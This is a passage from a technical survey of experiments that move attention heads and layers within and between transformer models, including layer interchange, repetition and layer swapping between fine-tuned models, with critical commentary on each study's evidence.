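Each SegFormer block normalizes the residual stream before its attention heads read it. For the keys and values, the block then shrinks the image grid with a learned convolution, which summarizes small patches of the image, and normalizes the result again. A head moved to a new depth can keep the preprocessing from its original block or use that of the new block.

Druzhinin compared these options in a network with 120 heads in 10 blocks. The network scored 0.9607 when every head used its own preprocessing.

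| Preprocessing for the moved heads | Change in mIoU |
|---|---|
| Each head's own | 0 |
| Shared first normalization | −0.0019 |
| Shared second normalization | −0.0125 |
| Shared convolution | −0.0206 |
| Shared convolution and second normalization | −0.0222 |
| The recipient block's own preprocessing | −0.0227 |

These losses are hundreds of times larger than those from single heads, partly because the interventions affect many heads at once. A head moved from block $i$ to a nearby block $r$ worked on the new block's stream, $x_r$, when it kept its original preprocessing, $P_i$, but failed with the new block's preprocessing, $P_r$. If $F$ is the head's own computation, then $F(P_i(x_r))$ worked and $F(P_r(x_r))$ failed. Druzhinin concludes that a head's function includes the path feeding it, not only its query, key, value and output matrices.

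The conclusion is reasonable as advice about what to move, but it needs one more control to support a claim about depth. A head trained behind one convolution would probably do badly behind another even if it stayed where it was, so the control should give some unmoved heads their neighbours' preprocessing. The result may also matter less for language models, because most have no such convolution. Usually only the first normalization comes before their heads. Sharing that step did by far the least harm in SegFormer, and an experimenter can fold its learned factors into the head.

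### Packing 120 heads into half the blocks

Druzhinin's largest test moved many heads together. Druzhinin first removed 80 of the 200 heads, one at a time and without retraining, which left 120 spread over all 40 blocks. Regrouping these into 20 blocks meant moving 48 of them, each by at most four blocks and with its own preprocessing. The feed-forward blocks stayed in place. Druzhinin then trained the moved heads and the feed-forward blocks before them for three passes.

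The control network kept its 120 heads in 40 blocks and was trained the same way on the same kinds of weights. Over three training runs, the regrouped network averaged 0.960686 and the control 0.960400. The regrouped network scored higher in every run, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.0005 to +0.0010, so Druzhinin claims only that the move did not measurably hurt performance. Tighter packing gave worse results. The network scored 0.0003 below its control with 14 attention blocks and 0.0013 below with 10.

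The matched control addresses the objection that training explains the result, but it doesn't show that the network needed the 48 moved heads. During the earlier thinning, cutting the network from 120 heads to 100 had slightly raised its score, and cutting it to 80 had lowered the score by only about 0.001. A network without the 48 heads might also have matched the control after the same training, and that comparison would be a better test of portability than the one Druzhinin made.

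The study covers one architecture and one fairly easy task, and Druzhinin had looked at the 572 evaluation images repeatedly during development. It provides decent evidence that some heads tolerate short moves, but no evidence that they tolerate long ones. The losses from tighter packing suggest that this tolerance is limited.

### Heads and attention patterns in language models

Researchers have mostly moved heads in language models to save memory or computation. Druzhinin moved single heads in a frozen model and compared each with both a deleted head and a fresh one. None of the experiments below does all of this, but they test parts of the same idea.

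Mu and colleagues transplanted only the attention pattern $A$, so that a layer reused the pattern from the layer before it but kept its own values and outputs. In four models of 7 to 70 billion weights, they first found that neighbouring layers have very similar patterns when averaged over all the heads in a layer. The similarity mostly vanished when they compared individual heads with the same number. Matching heads by number was no better than matching them at random, as one would expect if head numbers are arbitrary. Pairing each head with its most similar counterpart restored most of the similarity.

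When 17 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers shared attention patterns directly, without matching the heads, the model kept about 51% of its performance, averaged over 12 benchmarks. With LiSA, it kept 97%. LiSA adds a small network that rearranges the incoming patterns, and a low-compute approximation of the layer's own queries and keys that corrects the remaining mismatch. Another test, with 21 shared layers, measured each addition separately on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The intact model scored 65%, direct sharing 0%, the correction alone 0.6%, the rearrangement alone 47%, and both together 57%.

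Alignment made most of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show that reordering alone is enough, because the rearranging network can also blend patterns. Mu and colleagues trained that network on a billion tokens of text for this test. Some direct transplants also spanned many layers. In the 17-layer test, layers 17 to 31 each reused the previous layer's pattern, so layer 31 in effect received its pattern from layer 16. Depth also mattered. When only ten late layers shared patterns directly, the model kept 90% of its average performance, but its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 52% to 26%.

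Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, came closer to moving whole heads. Without retraining, they overwrote a head's query, key and value matrices with those of the most similar head in any earlier layer, but they did not copy the output matrix. Overwriting a head removes one computation and runs another twice. *No Free Swap* (2026), which moves whole layers, distinguishes this from a true exchange.

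With 10% of the attention weights shared, Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 43.4%. Two pruning methods that removed the same number of weights reduced it to 38.1% and 28.2%, so sharing weights between heads did less damage than removing them. At 30%, the score was 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because Cao and colleagues chose the most similar pairs first, the good result at 10% may reflect redundancy between near-duplicate heads rather than portability. Their similarity measure also used raw query and key weights, so it could have missed heads whose query and key matrices differ but have the same product.

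In *Pangu Light*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) moved complete sets of head weights between neighbouring layers. When the team removed a layer to shrink a model, it ranked the key-value groups from that layer and the one before it by the strength of their heads' outputs. The highest-ranked groups then formed the attention module of the surviving layer. Each group moved as a unit with its remaining query heads and their output weights, so queries stayed matched to the right keys.

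In a model cut down to 11 billion weights, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 30.2 with ordinary pruning to 33.1. Both versions were trained on 21 billion tokens before being tested, so the moved heads had plenty of opportunity to adapt. The gain shows that they were a better starting point than the weaker heads they replaced, but how well they worked before that training is unknown. A similar merger of feed-forward blocks brought no significant improvement. This is consistent with heads being easier to move, though the team gives few details of that attempt.

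The longest moves come from depth growth, in which researchers start training with a shallow model and repeatedly duplicate layers, letting the copies train independently. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, grew a model from four layers to 36, the depth of an ordinary model with 3 billion weights. They then traced its 12 strongest induction heads back through the duplications. All 12 descended from four heads in the original model, and ten came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. The early duplications disrupted the heads' ability to find repeated text, but further training quickly restored it.

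The ancestry suggests that a head's function can persist across large changes in depth, since an ordinary model of the same size showed no such repetition. But the first duplication copied all four layers, including any earlier heads that supplied the induction heads with their keys. This is consistent with Druzhinin's view that the path matters, and it leaves open whether the same heads would have kept their function without the rest of their layers.

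## Replacing, exchanging and repeating layers within a model

Whole layers are simpler to move than heads, because the attention module, the feed-forward block and their normalization factors travel together. Suppose a network runs layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Researchers have rearranged such layers in five main ways:

| Operation | Layers that run |
|---|---|
| Deletion of layer 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
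| Replacement of layer 2 by layer 3 | 1, 3, 3, 4 |
| Interchange of layers 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Parallel running of layers 2 and 3 | 1, then 2 and 3 on the same input, then 4 |
| Repetition of layer 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |

A network may tolerate one of these operations and fail under another, so a claim that two layers are "equivalent" means little unless it specifies the operation used to test them.

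### What replacement and interchange test

A short calculation shows how replacement and interchange differ. Let $g_i(x)$ be everything that layer $i$ adds to the residual stream when it reads the stream $x$. If layer $j$ comes next, the two layers together produce

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big) \approx x + g_i + g_j + J_j g_i.$$

Every term on the right is evaluated at $x$. The matrix $J_j$ is the Jacobian of $g_j$ and describes how layer $j$'s update responds to a small change in its input. The term $J_j g_i$ is the part of layer $j$'s update that depends on what layer $i$ has just written.

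Running layer $j$ first gives $x + g_i + g_j + J_i g_j$. The two updates themselves appear in both results and cancel, which leaves

$$\text{original} - \text{interchanged} \approx J_j g_i - J_i g_j.$$

If layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s instead, $g_j$ runs twice and the output is $x + 2g_j + J_j g_j$. Then

$$\text{replaced} - \text{original} \approx (g_j - g_i) + J_j(g_j - g_i).$$

If one layer marks nouns as plural, the next marks the text as French, and neither uses the other's result, then both Jacobian terms are zero and interchanging the layers does no harm. Replacing the first layer with the second, however, loses the plural mark and writes the French one twice. Tolerance of interchange therefore shows that two layers nearly commute, meaning that their order hardly matters, but not that they do the same thing. The reverse inference is safer, because interchanging two adjacent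 layers that compute the same function has no effect.

By the same expansion, deleting layer $i$ removes $g_i + J_j g_i$, while running both layers in parallel and adding their updates removes only $J_j g_i$. The expansion assumes that each layer responds almost linearly to its neighbour's update. This is least likely in the first layer, where the stream changes drastically. Layers that are further apart also interact with the layers between them.

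### Which layers tolerate which operation

Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, rearranged the 12 layers of BERT-base, an early language model with 110 million weights. They had fine-tuned it to sort pairs of sentences into three classes, which it did with 80% accuracy. Exchanging neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by only 2% on average, and exchanging layers that were further apart generally lowered it more. They also kept some layers in place and shuffled the rest. The median accuracy of the shuffled networks fell to chance only when three or fewer layers stayed in place.

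Zhao and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers learn very similar transformations. The calculation above shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from tolerance of reordering, and one of their own tests is evidence against it. When they built networks by repeating a single BERT layer 12 times, accuracy was at chance until they trained the networks further.

Much of the tolerance to exchanging layers seems to come from the architecture. In a small image network without skip connections, where each layer overwrites its input instead of adding to it, exchanging neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to chance. Adding layer normalization didn't help, but adding skip connections, which give the two layer orders a running sum to share, removed almost all of the damage.

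Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Deleting a layer or exchanging two adjacent layers typically preserved 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was exchanging the last two layers in Pythia. Among middle layers, exchange did less harm than deletion, as one would expect if the layers' individual updates matter more than the interactions between layers. Self-repair may make deletion look less harmful than it is.

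In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered many middle layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Measured by the median score across several benchmarks, the harm increased from running the layers in random order, to reversing them, to running them in parallel, to deleting them. The worst option was replacing them all with copies of the centre layer, which quickly reduced the model to chance. Like deletion, this removes the replaced layers' updates, but it also adds updates that don't belong there.

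In the parallel test, Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved the scores, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have supplied suitable input. The averaging itself may be part of the reason, because it divides the summed update of ten layers by ten, and about ten passes would restore its size.

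Performance fell most in mathematics. Running layers in parallel degraded the other benchmarks gradually, but the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell abruptly. Sun and colleagues attribute this to step-by-step reasoning depending on the order of the layers. A layer that carries out the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, so the term $J_j g_i$ from above is large, and reordering the layers or running them in parallel destroys that term.

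This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since GSM8K scores also fell steeply when layers were deleted, which keeps the remaining layers in order. GSM8K also requires a written solution, which a single arithmetic mistake can spoil, while most of the other tests only require the model to choose between given answers. But scores on ARC, a multiple-choice science exam, also fell steeply, so the format can't be the whole explanation either.

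### Two distances between layers

In *No Free Swap*, Gabriel Garcia measured both replacement and interchange of layers by the average KL divergence between the intact model's next-token predictions and the altered model's. For replacement, Garcia copied each layer of a pair over the other in turn and kept the larger divergence.

GPT-2-Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and Garcia tested all 276 pairs. The replacement distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs and below 0.05 for 18 of those. Nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8, and layers 4 and 5 were the closest, at 0.036. Every pair that included the first or last layer had a distance above 2.0. Garcia also reports an average over the two directions, which is about 0.001 for layers 4 and 5. That can't be right as defined, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one. Both measures rank the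 pairs almost identically, so the pattern probably holds even if the scale is uncertain.

Replacement and interchange gave similar distances for neighbouring layers in GPT-2, but their results differed in Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26 had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334, so they do different things but their order matters little.

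The advantage of interchange shrank as the layers got further apart. For adjacent layers in Qwen3-8B, the interchange distance was on average between a third and a half of the replacement distance, but for layers three apart the two were nearly equal. Garcia found the same trend in networks with 152 million weights trained from scratch, with either of two kinds of position encoding. The trend fits Druzhinin's finding that useful heads tolerate short moves, and gives no reason to expect layers to tolerate long ones.

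Training widens the gap between the two distances. Garcia compared neighbouring layers in two Pythia models, using published copies from different points in training. From the random start to the end of training, the average gap grew, though not steadily, from 0.035 to 0.263 in the 410-million-weight model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the 1.4-billion-weight model. The larger model had the larger average but the smaller median, 0.067 against 0.148, so a minority of highly specialized pairs accounts for much of its gap. These results don't show whether the trend continues in far larger models.

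Later layers may also amplify the error that a replacement introduces. Garcia estimated the largest factor by which each layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2-Medium this factor was below one for most late layers, but in Pythia-410M it rose to about 12 at the end of the network.

Garcia also replaced single heads in GPT-2-Medium, copying all four matrices from the partner layer. Each of the 80 replacements, 16 heads in each of five layer pairs, changed the output by less than 0.005. Garcia reads this as evidence that similarity is spread evenly across the heads. However, Garcia did not compare replacing heads with deleting them, and many heads contribute so little that deleting them might have had as small an effect. Garcia also singles out head 14 as a possible carrier of a generic function because it was the most similar head in three of the five pairs, but head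 numbers are arbitrary, so sharing a number does not connect heads in different layers.

### Choosing layers to remove

Garcia then used the two distances to decide which layers to remove from a model, and measured the damage by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. For comparison, the table includes SLEB, an existing pruning method that rescores the remaining layers after each removal.

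| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange distance | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| Replacement distance | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| SLEB | +11.2% | +28.3% |
| At random | +17.2% | +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the choice of distance changed the damage almost fivefold. But the 10.2% figure comes from a version that picked all three layers from one favourable region. Garcia's usual rule, which spreads the removals out, gave 15.3%, not much better than the random set. The striking result is therefore how badly replacement distance did. In Llama-3.1-8B, where most neighbouring layers had very low replacement distances, both methods tied with the random set. Both did clearly better than random when Garcia removed five layers.

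Another of Garcia's tests complicates the case for interchange. Across layer pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance predicted the damage from removing single layers better than interchange distance did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62). Replacement distance seems to be a reasonable guide overall, but its ranking was wrong for the few layers at the top.

Neither distance directly measures the effect of deleting a layer. Deletion removes $g_i + J_j g_i$, which can be large even when two layers commute perfectly or compute the same function. In GPT-2-Medium, deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, while replacing it with a copy of layer 4, its most similar neighbour, raised perplexity by 6.6%. This suggests that layer 5 is dispensable mainly because it contributes little.

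Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 and using the result in both places gave a KL divergence of 1.85, about 51 times that of replacement. The layers could still be similar, because two layers can do the same job with their heads and neurons in a different order, and averaging would then mix unrelated parts.

### Why small damages do not add

Removing layer 5 from GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, and removing layer 15 raised it by 5.4%. Removing both raised it by 11.8%, more than the 10.5% sum of the separate increases. Removing layer 13 as well brought the total increase to 22.3%, although the three separate increases sum to only 17.0%.

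Part of this excess comes from the scale. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so independent increases in loss multiply:

$$1.051 \times 1.054 \approx 1.108, \qquad 1.051 \times 1.054 \times 1.065 \approx 1.180.$$

If each removal did its damage independently, removing two layers would raise perplexity by 10.8% and removing three would raise it by 18.0%. The measured increases are larger, which suggests that each removal makes the next one more damaging.

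Early layers show the effect much more clearly. A version of SLEB that scored every layer only once ranked layers 2 and 3 as the least important in GPT-2-Medium. Removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. Perhaps each layer can compensate for the loss of the other. An experimenter can't predict the effect of removing several layers together from a list of layers that are harmless to remove one at a time. These layers therefore fail a simple test of composability, even though each seems dispensable on its own.

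### Repeating layers without retraining

Repeating a block of layers keeps every original layer and adds an extra pass through the block. If the block normally adds $g(x)$ to its input $x$, running it twice gives about $x + 2g + Jg$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $g$. The later layers then receive roughly twice the usual update, which they were not trained to handle.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tried every possible block of Gemma-2-2B, running each three times. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, every version scored below the original model's 68.75%, and some fell close to chance. Averaging the states from successive passes raised the score to 69.53%, but they had chosen the block using the same test. With the block fixed, the changes on five other tests ranged from −0.3 to +1.0 points, all within the reported error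 margins. Adding noise of the same size gave slightly lower scores than averaging the passes, so the extra passes may add something useful. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

A related method takes smaller steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, let each pass add only a fraction of its update. In the simplest version with two passes, each adds half:

$$x + \tfrac12 g(x) + \tfrac12 g\big(x + \tfrac12 g(x)\big) \approx x + g + \tfrac14 Jg.$$

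The result differs from the block's normal output, $x + g$, only by a small correction. A version of the method with settings fixed in advance improved a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight tests. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 2.6 points elsewhere, but these come from tables that show the best configuration for each model family. In Qwen3-1.7B, looping four middle layers raised the average score by 0.55 points, but looping six lowered it by 0.82 and looping all 28 halved it. The small gains are of practical interest, but they are weak evidence that a block can be reused, because the method stays so close to the original computation.

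Simply repeating layers can sometimes help as well. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B a second time improved its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Some of the gain may be luck, because this was the best of all the contiguous blocks tested, on one model and one benchmark. Blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6 ruined accuracy whether they were repeated or deleted, and the similarity between the layers' activations also dropped sharply at that layer.

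### Models built from copied blocks

Repeating layers works better in models that gained their depth by copying layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights by depth growth, duplicating middle layers. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, the best grown model scored 48.0%, compared with 34.6% for an ordinary model of the same size, and it used about 80% as much computation in training.

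The group then repeated a block of four middle layers in the finished models. This up to doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, even though they hadn't been trained with repeated layers. The ordinary model rarely benefited. One extra pass brought most of the improvement, two were usually best, and more than two lowered accuracy. This is probably because neighbouring blocks in the grown models started as copies and stayed similar enough for a block to work on its own output. How well a model tolerates repetition may therefore depend more on its training than on properties common to all transformers.

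Kapl and colleagues also trained a network that runs the same four layers six times. Layers four positions apart have identical weights, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. Yet exchanging layers in the middle did much more damage than in the ordinary or grown models. This network depends heavily on the order of its layers, unlike Qwen3-8B, whose neighbouring layers differ but can be exchanged. Giving the network separate layers at the beginning and end, and looping only the middle, made it tolerate exchanges again.

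Sharing weights across depth can make language models worse at answering factual questions. The fully looped network, with a sixth as many distinct layers as the ordinary 24-layer model, scored 15.1 against 18.6 on a combined measure of this ability. The loss may be smaller where a model needs to store few facts. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) trained small networks to make predictions from tables of data, and a single layer run repeatedly did about as well as six separate layers. In both cases, the looped networks were trained with repeated layers from the start, unlike BERT when Zhao and colleagues filled it with copies of one layer.

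These results suggest that a single layer is more a convenient unit for transplants than a natural one. The looped network's four-layer block is designed to be reused, but the layers inside it have to run in the right order. The grown models show traces of the same structure, since the relative size of their attention updates rises and falls in a four-layer cycle. A whole block of this kind might be portable even if transplanting one of its layers fails. Ordinary models have no preset block size, so an experimenter would first have to find the boundaries. A sharp break like the one at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is a sensible place to start.

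## Swapping parts between models fine-tuned from the same base

Moving a part between two models is much easier when both started as the same model. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. This usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two models' coordinates stay nearly aligned and layers can be moved without an adapter, as the six medical layers were.

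Shared ancestry also makes a success less informative. Suppose that the common base has weights $\theta_0$ and that fine-tuning changes the weights of layer $\ell$ by $\Delta_\ell$. If the changes are small, any smooth score $s$, such as the log-probability of the right answer, becomes

$$s(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx s(\theta_0) + \sum_\ell \nabla_\ell s(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_\ell .$$

Each layer contributes its own term to the sum, so layers from two fine-tuned models should combine almost additively, whether or not the network is modular. The formula doesn't guarantee that a few layers account for most of the sum. Swaps between related models therefore mainly test where a learned difference is located. They can't show whether independently trained networks develop the same modules.

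### Combining a language expert with a mathematics expert

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024). They wanted a model that could do mathematics in languages with few mathematical training examples, so they fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the mathematics experts on English word problems, and the language experts on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese that contained no mathematics.

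They then looked at which weights had changed. In the language experts, the attention weights of the first and last few layers had changed most. In the mathematics experts, the first 16 layers had hardly changed. Because the size of a change doesn't show how much it matters, they also reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics experts to their original values. The experts kept their improved scores, so those layers could be used for something else.

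The swap itself has four steps, with no training afterwards:

1. Start with the mathematics expert.
2. Overwrite its first three to five layers, and up to two of its last layers, with those of the language expert.
3. If desired, average the two experts' weights in one or two layers at each boundary.
4. Average the embeddings and the other weights that lie outside the layers.

The table shows average scores on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. All results in the swap column use the same default settings.

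| Language | Original model | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Both experts averaged | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The swap beat both experts in Swahili and Telugu, but it did worse than the mathematics expert in Bengali and much worse in Japanese. Over the four languages, the swapped models and the mathematics experts both average 32.7, so these averages don't support the abstract's claim of a 10% advantage over the individual experts. Choosing the best settings for each language raises the swap's average by only about one point. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the Japanese swap failed because their Japanese experts were weak and the original model was already fairly good at Japanese.

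The swap also fails the simplest test of composability, which is whether the two experts' gains add up. In Swahili, the language expert gained nothing and the mathematics expert gained 4.7 points, so adding the gains predicts a score of 29.4. The swapped model scored three points higher, so the language layers helped with mathematics only when they were combined with the mathematics expert's middle layers. In the other three languages, the swapped model scored between five and seven points below the sum. One likely reason is that both experts learned some of the same things, such as how to follow instructions, and the sum counts these twice.

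For Swahili, the group also fine-tuned the model on both datasets together, which gave an average score of 32.1, almost the same as the swap. The best swapped model scored 37.2, against 32.8 for the best jointly trained one, which the group selected from many training runs. TIES, a merging method that resolves conflicts between individual weights, averaged 29.5.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) compared layer swapping with several ways of training. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on MGSM in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

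| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models | 19.0% |
| Training on both datasets mixed together | 20.4% |
| Layer swap, with each expert trained only in the weights it contributes | 20.4% |
| Alternating training, with each dataset changing its own set of weights | 21.0% |
| Layer swap, with both experts fully trained | 21.5% |

The full swap beat mixed training by 1.1 points, or about three of MGSM's 250 questions per language. Bandarkar and Peng report statistically significant differences, but they tried three ways of dividing the weights and usually reported the best. Mixed training involves no such choice, so some of the lead may come from this selection.

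They ran a more direct test of localization in English. Training on mathematics raised the four models' average from 78.4% to 80.1%. When they then reset the first eight and last four layers, the models still averaged 79.8%, keeping about 80% of the gain. Resetting the middle layers instead left the average at 78.9%, keeping about 30%. The middle layers seem to hold more of the new skill, but they make up nearly two-thirds of the layers, so the concentration is modest.

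Surprisingly, experts with all their weights trained made better donors than experts with only the donated weights trained. Apparently, training weights that are later discarded can help the others learn. Bandarkar and Peng attribute the smooth fit between layers from different experts to the near-linear effect of small updates, in line with the formula above.

### Moving the middle layers of a reasoning model

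Models that reason at length usually do so in English, even when the question is in another language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. For each language, they also trained a version that reasoned in English but answered in that language. The English-reasoning versions scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

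Lasbordes and colleagues then tried to close this gap by moving blocks of ten neighbouring layers from an English specialist into the French one. Blocks that reached past layer 22 made the model reason in English, and early blocks brought little improvement. Layers 13 to 22 raised the French scores and kept the reasoning in French. Fine-tuning had changed these middle layers in similar directions across all their specialists, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, while the changes near the two ends of the network were much less alike.

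| Language | Own-language reasoning | After the swap | English reasoning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 125% |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% |

The European languages differ less than the percentages suggest. French, German and Spanish all gained about 2.5 points, and Spanish exceeds 100% because its gap was the smallest. The French result may be slightly inflated, because Lasbordes and colleagues chose the block by its French test scores. The German, Spanish and Swahili results are better evidence because they came from the same block without further tuning.

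The swap failed mainly in Chinese. With layers 13 to 22 from the English specialist, about 60% of the Chinese reasoning switched to English partway through. Swapping only layers 13 to 20 fixed this but brought less than one point of improvement. The swap also helped less on hard problems than on easy ones. In French, it closed only about half of the gap on AIME, a mathematics competition, but on grade-school problems the swapped model did better than the one that reasoned in English.

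When the French model received the same layers from the German or Chinese specialist, it scored 72.1 and 72.3, about the same as before the swap. The gain from the English layers therefore didn't come simply from mixing two models. The result also shows that middle layers from different specialists are nearly interchangeable, though the English ones are somewhat better. Lasbordes and colleagues think the English layers do better because the base model already reasons in a partly English internal format. Cleaner training data could also explain the difference, since the English examples were originals and all the others were machine translations.

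Lasbordes and colleagues trained each specialist model on about 10 billion tokens, so their models had drifted further apart than those of Bandarkar and colleagues, who trained on tens of thousands of examples. Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that longer training would make averaged layers necessary at the boundaries. Lasbordes and colleagues joined the layers directly, and at least in this case the models stayed compatible after fairly heavy fine-tuning.

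### Mixed halves and retrained layers

A merged model can also behave in ways that neither parent does. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, joined the lower layers of an aligned model, one fine-tuned to suit human preferences, to the upper layers of its base model. They tried every possible joining point in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 7 billion weights each. As they took more layers from the aligned model, the variety of content in the merged model's answers generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's.

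Variety of wording did not follow this pattern. In Llama 2's stories, it was higher than in either parent at 25 of the 31 possible joins, so it can't simply have come along with the donor's layers. Imperfectly matched halves may make word choice more erratic. However, the merged models usually balanced variety and quality better than the standard way of adding randomness to a model's output, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

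None of these swaps involved training after the move. Neural Organ Transplantation, a method from January 2026, is harder to interpret because it trains consecutive donor layers on text from a new domain and then inserts them into a recipient. The new skill comes from the training, and the insertion shows only that the recipient can use it. Measuring how much the donor's original layers contribute would require training randomly initialized layers in the same way and inserting them at the same place. If the experimenter also tunes the recipient afterwards, only its score before that tuning is good evidence of portability.

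### Choosing modules by their activations

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) transplanted units smaller than whole layers. They treated each weight matrix, such as a query matrix or one of the matrices in a feed-forward block, as a separate module. They ran both models on the same mathematics problems and measured the average size of each module's output. They then copied the 8 to 128 modules whose output sizes differed most, always from the better-scoring model to the worse one.

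One pair was Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and the other was Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. Yoon and colleagues used 50 test problems and varied how many tokens each model could write. The table gives some of their percentages as numbers of correct answers.

| Pair and token limit | Recipient before | Donor | Recipient after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 32 tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% |
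| Phi, 128 tokens | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi, 512 tokens | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemma, 256 tokens | 3 | 18 | 6 | 20% |
| Gemma, 512 tokens | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% |

The recovery of 300% means that the recipient gained three correct answers when the donor had been ahead by one. Yoon and colleagues interpret it as synergy between the moved modules and the rest of the recipient. But the recovery fraction is almost uninformative when the gap is a single question. If the recipient had gained one answer instead of three, the recovery would have been 100%. With the Phi limit at 256 tokens, both models got 17 right, so the fraction was undefined.

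Even the raw gains are hard to trust, because for each token limit Yoon and colleagues tried five different module counts and reported the one that did best on the same 50 problems. They don't report a comparison with randomly chosen modules. It is also unclear whether the models got better at mathematics. They had to put their final answer in a particular format, and the untuned Gemma model may have done badly partly because it didn't follow that instruction. At a limit of 32 tokens, success also depends heavily on how quickly a model reaches its answer.

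The method can also copy a query matrix without the matching key matrix, which would usually break a head. This does less harm between models fine-tuned from the same base because their matrices remain similar. A gain from such a transplant is therefore poor evidence that the copied matrix is a functional unit by itself.

### Swapping weights and swapping activations on the same input

Experimenters can give two related models the same prompt and exchange either a part's weights or its output. Let $f_{w_0}(x_0)$ be the part's output in the base model, where it has weights $w_0$ and reads the input $x_0$ from the stream. In the fine-tuned model, it has weights $w_1$ and reads $x_1$. The difference between the two outputs is

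$$f_{w_1}(x_1) - f_{w_0}(x_0) = \underbrace{f_{w_1}(x_0) - f_{w_0}(x_0)}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{f_{w_1}(x_1) - f_{w_1}(x_0)}_{\text{changed input}} .$$

Copying a part's fine-tuned weights into the base model captures only the effect of changes to those weights. Copying its activation from the fine-tuned model also captures the effect of changes to the part's input. A part can therefore look important even if fine-tuning never changed its weights, as long as changes to earlier parts altered its input.

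Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two operations in base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights. They studied simple instructions, such as answering in capital letters or avoiding commas. Open-ended text is hard to score after every small change, so they scored an internal signal instead. They averaged the difference an instruction made to the tuned model's residual stream, then measured how far each transplant moved the base model's stream in that direction.

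For the capital-letters task, moving activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights identified feed-forward neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads seriously harmed performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons create the instruction signal and the middle heads collect and route it. They also traced which neurons supplied the 20 top-ranked heads and found that, on average, about 35% of these neurons had also been identified by moving weights.

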